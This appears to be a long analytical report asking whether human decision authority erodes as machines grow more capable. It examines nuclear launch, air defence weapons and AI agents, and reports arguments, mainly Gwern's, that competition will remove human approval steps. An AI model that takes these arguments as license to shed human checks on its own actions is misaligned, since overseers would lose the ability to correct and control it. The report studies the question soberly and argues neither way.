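# Fields where people kept the final decision as machines became more capable

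## The claim that autonomy follows capability, and what would count against it

Airliners have been able to land themselves since the 1960s, yet every large airliner still carries two pilots. In June 1965 a British European Airways jet brought eighty passengers into Heathrow with an automatic system handling the flare, the last seconds before touchdown when the nose comes up and the descent slows. *Ear‐to‐ground* (1965), a notice in an aviation engineering journal, describes it as the first scheduled flight to do this. By March 1967 French regulators had approved the Caravelle jet for automatic landings in low visibility, according to a chronology in *The first autoland in commercial service?*. Rules for US airlines still require at least two pilots. The sentence "The minimum pilot crew is two pilots" appears in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) and was still there in February 2026.

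Many people believe that the more capable a machine becomes, the more its owners let it do without asking, and they believe this of AI in particular. If they are right, a rule that gives a person the final decision will last only until the machine improves. If they are wrong, or right only in some fields, such rules can last, and it is worth finding out why. Nuclear launch, medical prescribing, railways, courts and sport all have decades of relevant experience, as do several fields where a person no longer makes the final decision.

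### Capability, autonomy and caps

*Capability* is what a system can do, measured against a stated standard such as a skilled person's performance. *Autonomy* is what a system may do without a person's approval. The *coupling claim* is that people grant machines more autonomy as the machines become more capable. A *cap* is a law, rule or settled practice that keeps a decision with a person whatever the machine can do. The two-pilot rule appears to be a cap, as does a rule for smaller commercial aircraft in the eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations. *Composition of flight crew* requires a second in command on those aircraft if they have ten or more passenger seats, however good the autopilot is.

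Capability and autonomy can vary independently. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) illustrates this with a thought experiment about an AI agent, a program that takes actions such as browsing the web or running code. The agent, its tools and the request (help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI) stay the same, and only the user's role changes. When the user is an operator, the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports on demand. When the user is a consultant, the agent plans the work, does the reading and asks about the user's preferences. At the highest level of autonomy, the user only observes. A program with little capability can also have a lot of autonomy. For example, one that can only call a calculator may run all day with nobody watching.

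Some companies already separate capability from permission in their procedures. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a two-step review at ExxonMobil. Reviewers first rate what an agent can do on a five-point scale, and the rating sets a ceiling on what the company may allow. They then choose a permission at or below that ceiling by considering the risk, who would answer for a mistake, and whether anyone could reverse it. An engineer can roll back a change to a code repository but may not be able to undo a command to a chemical process. Zheng, Dong and colleagues compare agents to employees, who may be fully able to do a job and still need approval before they start. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) cautions that approval does not make an action any easier to undo.

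All of this shows that a gap between capability and autonomy is possible, but not that it survives ten years of cost-cutting, habit and competition. The coupling claim is about what happens over those ten years. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field, contrasts Feng and colleagues with an earlier scheme by Morris and colleagues, in which autonomy rises as capability progresses. The two positions could both be true, because developers can choose to limit a capable agent's autonomy but may mostly choose not to.

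### The case for the claim

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the independent essayist Gwern Branwen, is the classic statement of this claim. It answers a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver to decide whether to take it. He thought any program that works out the best action could likewise show its result to a person instead of carrying it out. Such a program is called a "tool AI", and one that goes on to act is called an "agent AI". Gwern replied that people who use tools will lose to people who use agents.

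His economic argument starts from the slowest step in a process. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to dominate the total. If a person's approval takes a share *h* of the time, and the machine's part becomes *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*),

which can never exceed 1/*h*. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading. Where a human overseer accounts for half the delay, no improvement in the algorithm can do more than double the speed.

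If a person spends six minutes of an hour-long job checking the machine's work, dropping the check saves a tenth of the time, which hardly seems worth any added risk. If the machine becomes ten times faster, the job takes 11.4 minutes, and the same six-minute check takes up more than half of it. The machine's improvement has strengthened the case for dropping the check, even though the check is no slower or worse than before. This ties autonomy to capability and not just to thrift. Gwern goes further, arguing that at some point it may be worth replacing the person with a machine that is inferior in many other respects, so long as it is faster or cheaper.

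Accuracy can push in the same direction. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the players, many of whom were not grandmasters, mainly chose among moves that several programs suggested. On Gwern's account, human mistakes began to decide games around 2007, some as trivial as a misclick, and the human share of the work shrank to preparing openings. An overseer who rarely does the task also loses the skill to judge it, and ends up introducing more errors than he corrects. If that happens in a field where mistakes injure people, keeping the person is not the cautious choice. Gwern suspects that it has happened with airline pilots, and doubts that they make flying safer overall. This is hard to settle because accident records include the errors pilots make but not the accidents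 they prevent.

People also give machines more autonomy as they come to trust them, and each year without a bad outcome makes the human check feel more like a formality. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a small example from the company's coding agent. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Some of that increase comes from familiarity, which can grow even when the machine hasn't changed.

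Competition turns these individual incentives into pressure on everyone. A trading firm that keeps people in its decisions is slower than one that doesn't. Gwern was unsurprised when runaway software nearly ruined the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, because he thought its competitors couldn't keep many human checks and stay profitable either. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a more recent version of this commercial argument, saying that AI companies build systems that act because such systems make business sense and users want them.

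Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because a system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which experiments to run will learn better than one that can't. AlphaGo, the Go program, trained first on records of human games and became superhuman only after playing against itself. The argument may well be right about how to build capable systems, but it bears less on caps than it seems to, because the actions it describes mostly take place inside training. Even if a program selects its own training examples, a doctor can still decide whether to sign the prescriptions it proposes.

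The economic argument is the most serious one, but its force varies by field. Amdahl's law matters most where decisions are fast and frequent. Where approval takes a minute at the end of a process lasting months, removing it saves almost no time. Two pilots do not slow an aircraft down, and their wages, though a real expense, do not grow as the autopilot improves. The argument therefore gives reason to expect uneven results, with caps in trading and similar fields going early.

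Gwern also concedes that legal regulation, fear of rare disasters and worry about many machines failing together "may slow or stop the adoption of Agent AIs", but insists that the pressure to delegate will always be there. The weak version of this claim is that some pressure always exists, which no lasting cap on autonomy could refute. The strong version is that the pressure eventually overcomes every cap, so that autonomy catches up with capability. A lasting cap would be a counterexample to the strong version.

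### Three tests for a counterexample

A field counts against the strong version if it passes all of these:

1. Capability: the machine performs the task at least as well as the person.
2. Authority: the decision nevertheless stays with the person.
3. Effect: the person's decision actually changes outcomes.

A field that fails on capability is a case of *capability lag*. People stayed because the machine was not yet good enough, as the coupling claim predicts. It is hard, though, to decide what counts as "the task". Aviation came to trust the machine over the pilot for landing in dense fog. Brown and Gurney, in *Manual landings in Category 3 conditions*, report a general international view that below 400 metres of runway visibility an aircraft needed an automatic system able to keep working after a fault. But pilots do much more than land. The contrast between automatic landing and the two-pilot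 crew therefore does not yet settle whether the claim holds, because the machine has to match the person on the decision the person keeps, not just on a related task.

Failure on authority means that the *cap moved*. This is obvious when the job ceases to exist, but often it is harder to see, and two military terms help. A human is *in the loop* when the system cannot act until a person approves the particular action. A human is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* distinguishes both from full automation, in which no person has any part. A shift from in the loop to on the loop can leave the same operator at the same screen, but it still transfers authority, because the machine now goes ahead when the operator is distracted instead of waiting for approval.

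Caps on autonomy can also narrow without disappearing, when the person still decides the unusual cases but no longer the routine ones. The test therefore applies to particular decisions rather than whole professions. Ten years of human authority over a machine that caught up last year is weak evidence against the claim, because only the time since the machine matched the person should count.

The third kind of failure is *nominal control*, in which a person formally decides but in practice almost always confirms the machine's output. Gwern calls such people "rubberstamps". A survey of laws and regulations would miss this failure because the cap is intact on paper. A high rate of agreement is a warning sign, though not proof. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts, but a careful reviewer of mostly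 harmless requests might approve about as many. What the person does when the machine is wrong is far more informative. A veto that someone uses only once in forty years can still count as real control if that one use mattered.

The capability and effect tests are difficult to pass together, which is probably the main reason clean counterexamples are hard to find. If the machine is at least as good as the person, many of the person's interventions will make things worse, as they did in advanced chess. The effect test requires only that the outcome depend on the person, not that the person improve it. A field that passes all three tests may therefore be accepting worse average results, higher spending or delays to keep its cap on autonomy, even after the machine has caught up. The strong version of the coupling claim implies that nobody does this for long.

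### Why the caps that gave way matter

A condition helps to explain why caps survive only if it is more common where caps held than where they gave way. Nuclear launch, the cockpit and the courtroom are natural places to look for lasting caps, but a list of surviving caps can't show why they lasted. Even if every cap on the list guarded against deaths, danger may be just as common among the caps that fell. Some of those clearly did involve danger, since air defence systems, lifts and driverless taxis can all kill people.

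Memory makes the problem worse, because lost caps are easier to forget than surviving ones, so a casual list will lean towards survivors. Few people now think of a lift operator as someone who kept a decision from a machine, because the job vanished so completely that riding alone seems natural. There are also few usable cases, and the fields differ in many ways at once, which rules out anything like a statistical test.

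Comparisons within a single field avoid some of this problem. Airliners used to carry a flight engineer, a third crew member who looked after the engines and other systems. Airlines dropped the flight engineer but kept the second pilot, even though both worked in the same cockpits, for the same airlines, under the same regulators. A crash would have been equally terrible with either of them aboard, so fear of crashes alone cannot explain the difference, and something the flight engineer lacked must have protected the second pilot.

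## Nuclear launch authority

If fear of disaster were enough to keep a person in charge, it should work best for nuclear launch, where a mistake would do the most harm. Unusually, engineers designed a replacement for the person decades ago. By several accounts, Soviet officials considered a fully automatic launch system and rejected it, which makes this case more informative than one in which nobody had the option to automate.

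### From warning to launch in the United States

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that a president's decision to launch nuclear weapons is supposed to come at the end of a process that runs through many connected systems. He adds that leaders may have days or weeks to decide. They have only minutes under *launch on warning*, where the president orders retaliation before the enemy's warheads land. Pressure to automate should be greatest there, so it is the case to watch.

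Warning of a missile attack begins with satellites, whose infrared sensors detect the heat of a missile's engine soon after ignition. Computers on the ground estimate where the missile came from and where it is heading. Minutes later, when the missile has climbed above a radar's horizon, the radar provides a second track. The military wants both because the two kinds of sensor fail for different reasons. For example, sunlight can cause a false detection by an infrared sensor but not by a radar.

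Officers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian warning command in Colorado, have a few minutes to judge whether a reported attack is real. If they think it may be, a conference call brings in senior commanders and, if the threat still seems real, the president. An officer presents options that planners prepared long before. A missile from Russia takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a submarine off the coast can take half that or less, so the president may have well under ten minutes to choose. No law requires the defence secretary, the generals or Congress to agree.

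To order a launch, the president proves their identity by reading a code from a card to the Pentagon's war room. The staff there then write a short encrypted message containing the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. In an underground control centre for Minuteman missiles, two officers check the message against codes from a safe and turn their keys together. This counts as one vote, and a launch needs two votes from the squadron's control centres. Missiles cannot be recalled after launch. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a critic of the system, estimated that land-based missiles could launch about five minutes after the president's order, and submarine missiles after about fifteen.

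| Step | What happens | Who or what does it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Satellites and radars detect and track missiles | Automatic |
| Assessment | Officers judge whether the attack is real | People, working from computer displays |
| Decision | The president picks an option or declines to act | One person |
| Authentication | The president proves his or her identity with a code | People |
| Launch order | Staff compose a coded message and networks carry it | People, then automatic |
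| Crew action | Officers check the codes and turn keys | People |
| Flight | Missiles steer to their targets | Automatic |

Launch crews are strictly in the loop, since no missile flies until they act, but their job is to check that an order is authentic, not to judge whether it is wise. The president and the officers who assess the warning therefore exercise most of the judgement. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training for launch duty, asked how he could know that an order had come from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and later discharged him.

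### Perimeter

By the 1980s, Soviet leaders feared that accurate American missiles, fired from submarines close by, could kill them before they gave any order. Their answer was Perimeter, a system Western writers often call the "Dead Hand". Development began in 1974, flight tests followed from 1979, and the system entered service in January 1985.

Valery Yarynich, who worked on Perimeter, described its logic to the magazine *Wired*. The system stays mostly dormant until a high official switches it on in a crisis. It then monitors seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detects them, it checks whether the links to the General Staff still work. If they do, and perhaps fifteen minutes to an hour pass with no further sign of attack, the system shuts down, on the assumption that someone who can order retaliation is alive. If the links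 no longer work, it passes launch authority to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.

According to David Hoffman, a journalist who wrote a history of the late Cold War arms race, three duty officers in that bunker would have to decide whether to launch a set of small command rockets. The rockets would fly across the country, broadcasting launch orders to any remaining missiles. Hoffman also reports that the Soviets had drawn up a version with no human step, but thought it crazy once they saw it on paper.

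Accounts differ on whether a launch required a human decision once the system was active. In *The New York Times* in 1993, Blair described a system that used sensors and broken communication links to trigger the rockets without any decision by officers, though by 2007 he was calling it "semi-automatic". Pavel Podvig, a researcher on Russian nuclear forces, holds that a launch has always needed further human input. Former Soviet officials also contradicted one another in interviews in the early 1990s. General Varfolomey Korobushin described a system that would launch everything automatically once someone had activated it. General Andrian Danilevich said that the military had considered automatic triggers but rejected them as too dangerous, and as unnecessary once early warning improved. Viktor Surikov, who helped run a Soviet missile institute, said that designers had produced an automatic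 system but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev had turned it down on Korobushin's advice.

The later accounts mostly support the version in which duty officers made the final decision, and a rejected automatic design would explain the confusion. But all of this evidence comes from the memories of a few insiders, some of whom had reason to make the system sound safer or more frightening than it was.

Even in Hoffman's account, Perimeter took over part of the decision. Three officers would receive the power to act only after the machine had determined that a nuclear attack had happened and that the leadership was dead. The officers would have been underground with their links gone, so they would have had little means of checking either finding. Nobody knows whether such officers would ever have refused, so their control could have been real or merely nominal.

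Yarynich argued that Perimeter also made war less likely. A leader who received an alarming report could switch it on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow even if the report was true. If Yarynich was right, automating part of the process gave the leader more time to decide.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other American command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. Officers meanwhile checked with the satellite and radar sites, which were tracking no missiles, and concluded within about six minutes that there was no attack.

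In the early hours of 3 June 1980, the screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two incoming missiles and then more than two hundred. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing in a way that didn't fit a real attack, different command posts saw different figures, and the sensors showed no launches. The duty officers called off the alert. The false warning appeared again three days later. Engineers traced the fault to a failed chip, worth less than a dollar, in the equipment that relayed NORAD's messages.

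Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty in the warning centre near Moscow, could not confirm the report in time, because Soviet radars could not detect the missiles until they came over the horizon. He thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new system. He reported a false alarm, though he later put his confidence at about even. Investigators concluded that the satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

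Petrov was probably more right than he knew. Suppose that a warning system never misses a real attack. If *a* is the chance of an attack in a given year and *f* is the number of convincing false alarms a year, then the share of alarms that are real is

*a* / (*a* + *f*).

From late 1979 to late 1983 the two superpowers had four serious false alarms between them, or about one a year. Even if the chance of an attack was as high as one in a hundred each year, only about one alarm in a hundred would have been real. A better sensor reduces the rate of false alarms, but because an attack is so unlikely, that rate must become tiny before an alarm by itself justifies a launch.

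People changed what happened next in these incidents, which meets the effect test, but they did so when assessing the alarm, not at the moment of launch. The incidents don't prove that a person prevented a nuclear war. Petrov could not launch anything, and his superiors had other information besides his report. Podvig has cautioned that the popular story is too simple, since Soviet commanders would have looked for more than a satellite report before firing. In the American cases, the alarm never reached the stage of a presidential decision.

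### The case for an American Dead Hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019) that the United States should consider automating its nuclear response. They assumed that deterrence works only if an enemy is sure of retaliation. Hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles were shortening the time between the first warning and the first explosion, a problem they called "attack-time compression", while the American command system was getting old. If people need ten minutes to assess the warning, brief the president, decide and transmit the order, they have time to respond to a missile that arrives in thirty minutes, but not to one that arrives in ten. An enemy who noticed this might be tempted to kill the president first.

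They proposed an AI-based system that would detect an attack and direct the forces according to responses chosen beforehand. A president could choose those responses with advisers over weeks, instead of in a few minutes after being woken. On this view, the existing procedure gives human judgement too little room, and the machine would only carry out what a person had carefully decided. This is also Gwern's argument about the slowest step in a process, except that here the enemy's missiles have become faster.

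Shanahan, still head of the Pentagon's AI centre, publicly rejected the idea within weeks, calling nuclear command the one area where he would hold back on AI. Luke O'Brien replied in *Whither Skynet? An American "Dead Hand" Should Remain a Dead Issue* (2019).

The strongest objection is that the United States does not have to fire before the warheads land, because missile submarines at sea would survive and could retaliate hours or days later. A surprise attack threatens the president and the communication links more than it threatens the weapons. More airborne command posts, sturdier radios and a clear line of succession would address that threat directly.

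Speed also makes the false-alarm problem worse. Perimeter requires explosions on home soil before it fires, so it would not have responded to the false reports of missiles in flight in 1979, 1980 and 1983. A system that had to respond before a hypersonic missile landed would have to act on the kind of warnings that proved false in those years. Engineers also could not test such a system properly, because they can simulate nuclear attacks but have no record of real ones to train it on or measure it against.

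A further drawback of choosing responses in advance is that the president has to imagine the attack, and its details may matter enormously. For example, a rogue commander might launch a single missile, or a third country might disguise its attack as Russian. Petrov's reasoning depended on noticing that five was an unusual number of missiles for an attack, and a list of prepared responses would have had to include that case.

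Lowther and McGiffin were right, though, that the American arrangement depends on having enough time. If an enemy learned to find the submarines, waiting would no longer be safe, and the objection based on submarines would be much weaker.

### What governments have promised

People made nuclear launch decisions long before most of the public promises to keep it that way, which date from 2022 or later. Differences in the wording of these promises matter because a launch has several stages, and few of the promises cover all of them.

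In a joint paper to a Non-Proliferation Treaty conference in August 2022, the United States, Britain and France committed to keeping human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. This is the broadest version of the commitment, since it covers both the warning that informs a decision and the launch crews who execute it. Shanahan points out that the paper doesn't mention AI. He adds that an early draft of the US State Department's declaration on military AI contained nearly the same commitment, but that the published text omits nuclear weapons.

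In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". This wording covers only the decision itself, not the steps before or after it. A country could let software assess the warning of an attack and draft the options for responding, and still honor the statement as long as its leader gave the order.

Congress wrote its own version into law the following month. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* makes it national policy that AI "should not compromise" the integrity of nuclear safeguards, including the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. This protects the steps from the order to the launch and assumes that the president makes the decision. The section also supports using AI before that decision, to strengthen early-warning networks. It is a statement of policy with no penalty or enforcement procedure.

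The Arms Control Association has collected later statements, including the national reports for the 2026 treaty conference. In its report, the United States promises to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. The Biden administration's 2022 nuclear review had applied the phrase to "all actions critical to" informing and executing them. One could read the new wording as requiring a person somewhere in each stage but no longer at every critical action, although its drafters may have intended no change. Russia reported that human judgement plays "a decisive role", with strict oversight by its highest leaders. It has opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that they have no clear legal definition. France referred back to the 2022 paper. In a November 2025 white paper, China called for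 people to take ultimate responsibility and for human control of all relevant weapons.

North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces provides for an automatic and immediate strike if an attack endangers the country's command system. The law does not make clear whether a machine would launch the strike or officers would do so under standing orders.

These promises have no agreed definitions, and the Arms Control Association knows of no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice or enforce it. It is therefore unclear which systems would comply. Perimeter arguably meets the Biden–Xi formula, because there are three officers in the bunker. It is debatable whether it meets Russia's own standard of oversight by the highest leaders, since they would have switched it on, but it is meant to work after they are dead. Even the Lowther and McGiffin system might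 pass as human control over the decision, because a president would have chosen the responses, though it would be hard to argue that carrying them out involved positive human actions.

Verification would be difficult even if governments agreed on a definition. They can count one another's silos by satellite, but they can't see whether a person or a program approves a step. That depends on software and procedures that every nuclear state keeps secret and could change without outward sign.

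The nuclear powers that made these promises gave up little by doing so. But none of them added a condition such as "until machines are reliable enough", so the promises as written do not expire when the technology improves.

### The ban in the 2027 defence bill

In June 2026, the US Senate Armed Services Committee approved an annual defence bill that would prohibit the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). A ban in law would go further than a statement of policy, and members of both parties had sought one in 2023.

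Most of the committee's language on AI follows a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and the Republican majority accepted it into the draft. As introduced, their *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* applies the nuclear ban "except as may be provided in another statute". Under that exception, an existing law that allowed the practice would override the ban. A later Congress could do so even without the exception.

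The U.S. Congress' *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), from Senator Elissa Slotkin, would forbid the Pentagon to use AI for "the execution of launching or detonating" a nuclear weapon. That wording describes the steps after the president's order rather than the decision itself, which the committee's clause addresses. Liang notes that the committee left out a ban on AI in nuclear targeting proposed by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand. Software could therefore still help choose the targets presented to a president under the committee's clause.

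The bill has met opposition for reasons unrelated to AI. Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version in July to protest the war with Iran, according to War on the Rocks, an online journal on military affairs. A motion to begin debate failed 50 to 46. Eight days later the House passed its own version 216 to 212, with most Democrats opposed for the same reason (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The House committee's text on AI is much less detailed, directing the Pentagon to update its own directive and giving it more discretion.

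Any final law has to reconcile the two bills. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reported in mid-November that committee staff were negotiating a compromise and that both would expire if Congress did not finish by 3 January 2027. The nuclear clause was still not law at the start of December. The talks were then in their final stretch, and party leaders were considering combining the bill with one that funds the government, according to Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*.

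American presidents have kept the launch decision since the start of the nuclear age even though no statute forbids giving it to a machine, so human control depends less on a legal ban than one might expect. A ban would mainly make this practice harder to change, because a president who wanted an automatic system would have to ask Congress in public.

### Why people kept the decision

Submarines are a large part of why people kept the decision to launch. They can survive a first strike, so a government that has them can retaliate a week later and gains little from deciding in seconds. This weakens the economic argument for removing the human decision, which is the slowest step. The Soviet Union, which was more afraid of losing its leaders and communications in a surprise attack, automated more than the United States did, and this fits the explanation. But survivable weapons can't be the full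 explanation, because the United States has also kept the option of launching its silo-based missiles on warning, and people still make that decision even though speed matters a great deal.

Leaders also want to keep this power for themselves. When a trading firm automates, its owners replace the traders, but a president who automated nuclear launch would be replacing himself. In 1962 John F. Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, which tightened central control. The American, British and Soviet governments all had a strong reason to arrange for retaliation without a leader, and each delegated some of the power to people rather than machines. Dwight Eisenhower authorised certain commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from the president. British prime ministers write letters telling their submarine commanders what to do if the government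 is destroyed. The Soviet Perimeter system, on most accounts, left the decision to duty officers.

The third explanation is that nobody can undo a mistaken launch. This makes an error more serious, and it also keeps people from coming to trust a machine in the usual way, through a record of routine use. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, for example, gave it more freedom after hundreds of sessions in which little went wrong. Nuclear launch has no routine cases to build up such a record, and even forty years without a mistaken launch would not show that the machine would judge a real attack correctly.

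Capability lag could still explain why people kept the decision. Soviet satellites mistook sunlight for missiles in 1983, and Danilevich said automatic triggers were rejected because they were dangerous, which a supporter of the coupling claim could read as "not good enough yet". No country with such a system has ever come under nuclear attack, so it is unknown whether any machine would recognise one as well as a person. The field clearly passes the authority test, and it passes the effect test at the assessment stage. Evidence on capability is missing, so nuclear launch is weaker evidence against the coupling claim than its long history suggests.

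### AI in the warning

A leader can keep full formal authority over a launch decision and still lose much of the control over it if a machine determines what the leader believes. Shanahan counts automatic launch among the gravest risks of AI in nuclear operations, but considers it well understood and fairly easy to prohibit. He considers AI's indirect influence on leaders' beliefs subtler and less well understood. In September 2025 he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures, but he thought it was almost certain to spread into neighbouring systems.

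That boundary is hard to enforce. The US Air Force alone has more than a hundred separate systems for nuclear command and communications, and many ordinary sensors and intelligence networks feed into them. A program that labels objects in satellite images for conventional purposes may influence a report used in a nuclear briefing, and the people at the briefing may not know. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators in March 2025 that his command would use AI to speed up decision-making while keeping it subordinate to human authority. Keeping AI subordinate preserves the president's right to decide, but it does not ensure the quality of the information the president receives.

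*Automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine too much, makes this worse, and Shanahan expects it to be strongest under time pressure and stress. A president who has six minutes to decide and is given a confident assessment and a recommended option could easily simply approve the machine's output.

The officers on duty in 1979 and 1980 recognized the false alarms because they could check their displays against satellites and radars that reported separately. If each of two independent channels gives a false alarm on one occasion in a hundred, both will do so together on about one in ten thousand. If the same software interprets both channels, a single fault can cause a false alarm in both. The rate of joint false alarms may then rise towards one in a hundred, while the screen still shows two sources in agreement.

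AI could also improve early warning. Better software might have recognised the sunlight on the clouds in 1983, and Shanahan accepts that AI could make warnings more consistent. But he fears false confidence, and he also fears that AI could allow one country to track another's submarines and mobile missiles. Leaders could then no longer count on being able to wait, and they would have a reason to want faster decisions, whatever they had promised.

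He proposes that American leaders require analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. However, analysts can disclose only the uses they know about, and a label that a program attached to an image several steps earlier may have reached them as fact.

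## Conventional weapons and air defence

The armed forces that keep people in the decision to launch nuclear weapons have let other weapons fire by themselves for more than forty years. They began with defences against missiles that arrived too fast for a person to react. They are now moving towards attack weapons that also need no human approval to fire, and in 2026 governments, courts and an AI company disputed how far that should go.

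### Ships that defend themselves

In 1980 the US Navy began fitting its ships with Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun with its own radar. It is a last resort against missiles that have got past the ship's other defences. The crew decides beforehand whether the gun may fire by itself, and its settings define a threat mainly by speed and course. In automatic mode the gun searches, picks a target, fires, tracks its own bullets to correct its aim, and stops when it calculates that the target is gone. A sailor can order it to hold fire, but the gun fires without waiting for anyone's approval.

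An officer would take too long to approve fire on each missile. A radar 20 metres above the sea cannot detect a missile flying at 5 metres until it comes within about 28 kilometres, because the curve of the earth hides it. The missile then arrives in about a minute and a half at 300 metres a second, just under the speed of sound, or in 35 seconds at 800 metres a second. The Phalanx gun can hit it only over roughly the last kilometre and a half, which even the slower missile crosses in five seconds. If several missiles arrive together, an officer who must confirm each one will probably still be confirming the first when the second hits.

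Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, covers a much larger area and can engage more than a hundred targets at once. In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (2022), the philosopher Jovana Davidovic describes how officers control it. The commander chooses "doctrines", sets of instructions for the threats the ship may meet, and can set each doctrine to one of four levels of autonomy. For example, a commander might let Aegis respond to fast missiles on its own but require approval before it fires at anything that could be an airliner. The commander still exercises judgement, but earlier and about a whole class of targets.

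Keeping the decision with the crew does not guarantee a better result. In July 1988 the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The crew themselves decided to fire. Their equipment correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but some of them reported that it was descending towards the ship.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a land-based system that defends against aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its software uses speed, height and flight path to classify what the radar detects, and checks for the coded radio signal that friendly aircraft send. In semi-automatic mode an operator approves each launch, while in automatic mode the system launches unless an operator stops it.

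On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The software had classified the jet as a missile aimed at the battery's radar, and the Tornado's identification signal was not working. The American operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. British investigators found that the software's criteria for that kind of missile were far too broad. The operators made the final decision, but they had little to go on except the software's mistaken classification, so their control was close to nominal.

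Commanders then told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, which added a human step before any launch. On 2 April a battery detected what looked like a ballistic missile, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready. By later accounts the battery was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The target was an American F/A-18, and its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

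The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and published a summary in 2005. Coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot had engaged nine ballistic missiles. With so many friendly aircraft in the air, even a very rare misclassification was likely to kill someone, for the same reason that most nuclear alarms are false. The board also found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, and it recommended giving them more involvement and control, supported by new displays and training. The Army kept the automatic mode because a volley of ballistic missiles would still leave no time for operators to approve each launch. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the accidents, was still warning in 2017 that people are bad at watching a machine for hours and then intervening within seconds.

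After the accidents, the Army reduced autonomy only where it could tolerate the delay. The coupling claim holds when a missile is seconds away, because the machine does something people cannot and people let it do so.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

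The directive doesn't require a person to approve each shot, though many people think it does. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, reads it as allowing a person to assess the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself (cited in Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). On that reading, the directive allows a human in the loop, a human on the loop, or neither once the weapon is on its way.

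The directive works mainly through a *gatekeeper*, a body that must give permission before anyone may use an automated system. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and a group of three with some different members must approve it again before deployment. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review for an "urgent military need", though Congress now requires notice of any waiver within 30 days. Defences such as Phalanx do not need the senior review if an operator supervises them and they protect a crewed ship or base from attacks that leave little time to respond. The 2012 directive therefore left in place the automated weapons that the forces already relied on.

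There are good arguments against requiring a person to approve each shot. Lauren Kahn, a military technology analyst, points out in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025) that the Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch, because manual corrections make a crash more likely. The pilot remains responsible even while not steering. Kahn worries that adding a person who is prone to automation bias creates a false sense of security.

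Davidovic argues that testing can weaken human control. Suppose a targeting program is usually right, but operators distrust it whenever an object resembling a school bus appears nearby. Developers may remove the distracting detail from the display, and the operators then agree with the program more often. Accuracy improves, but the developers have steered the operators toward accepting the program's answer.

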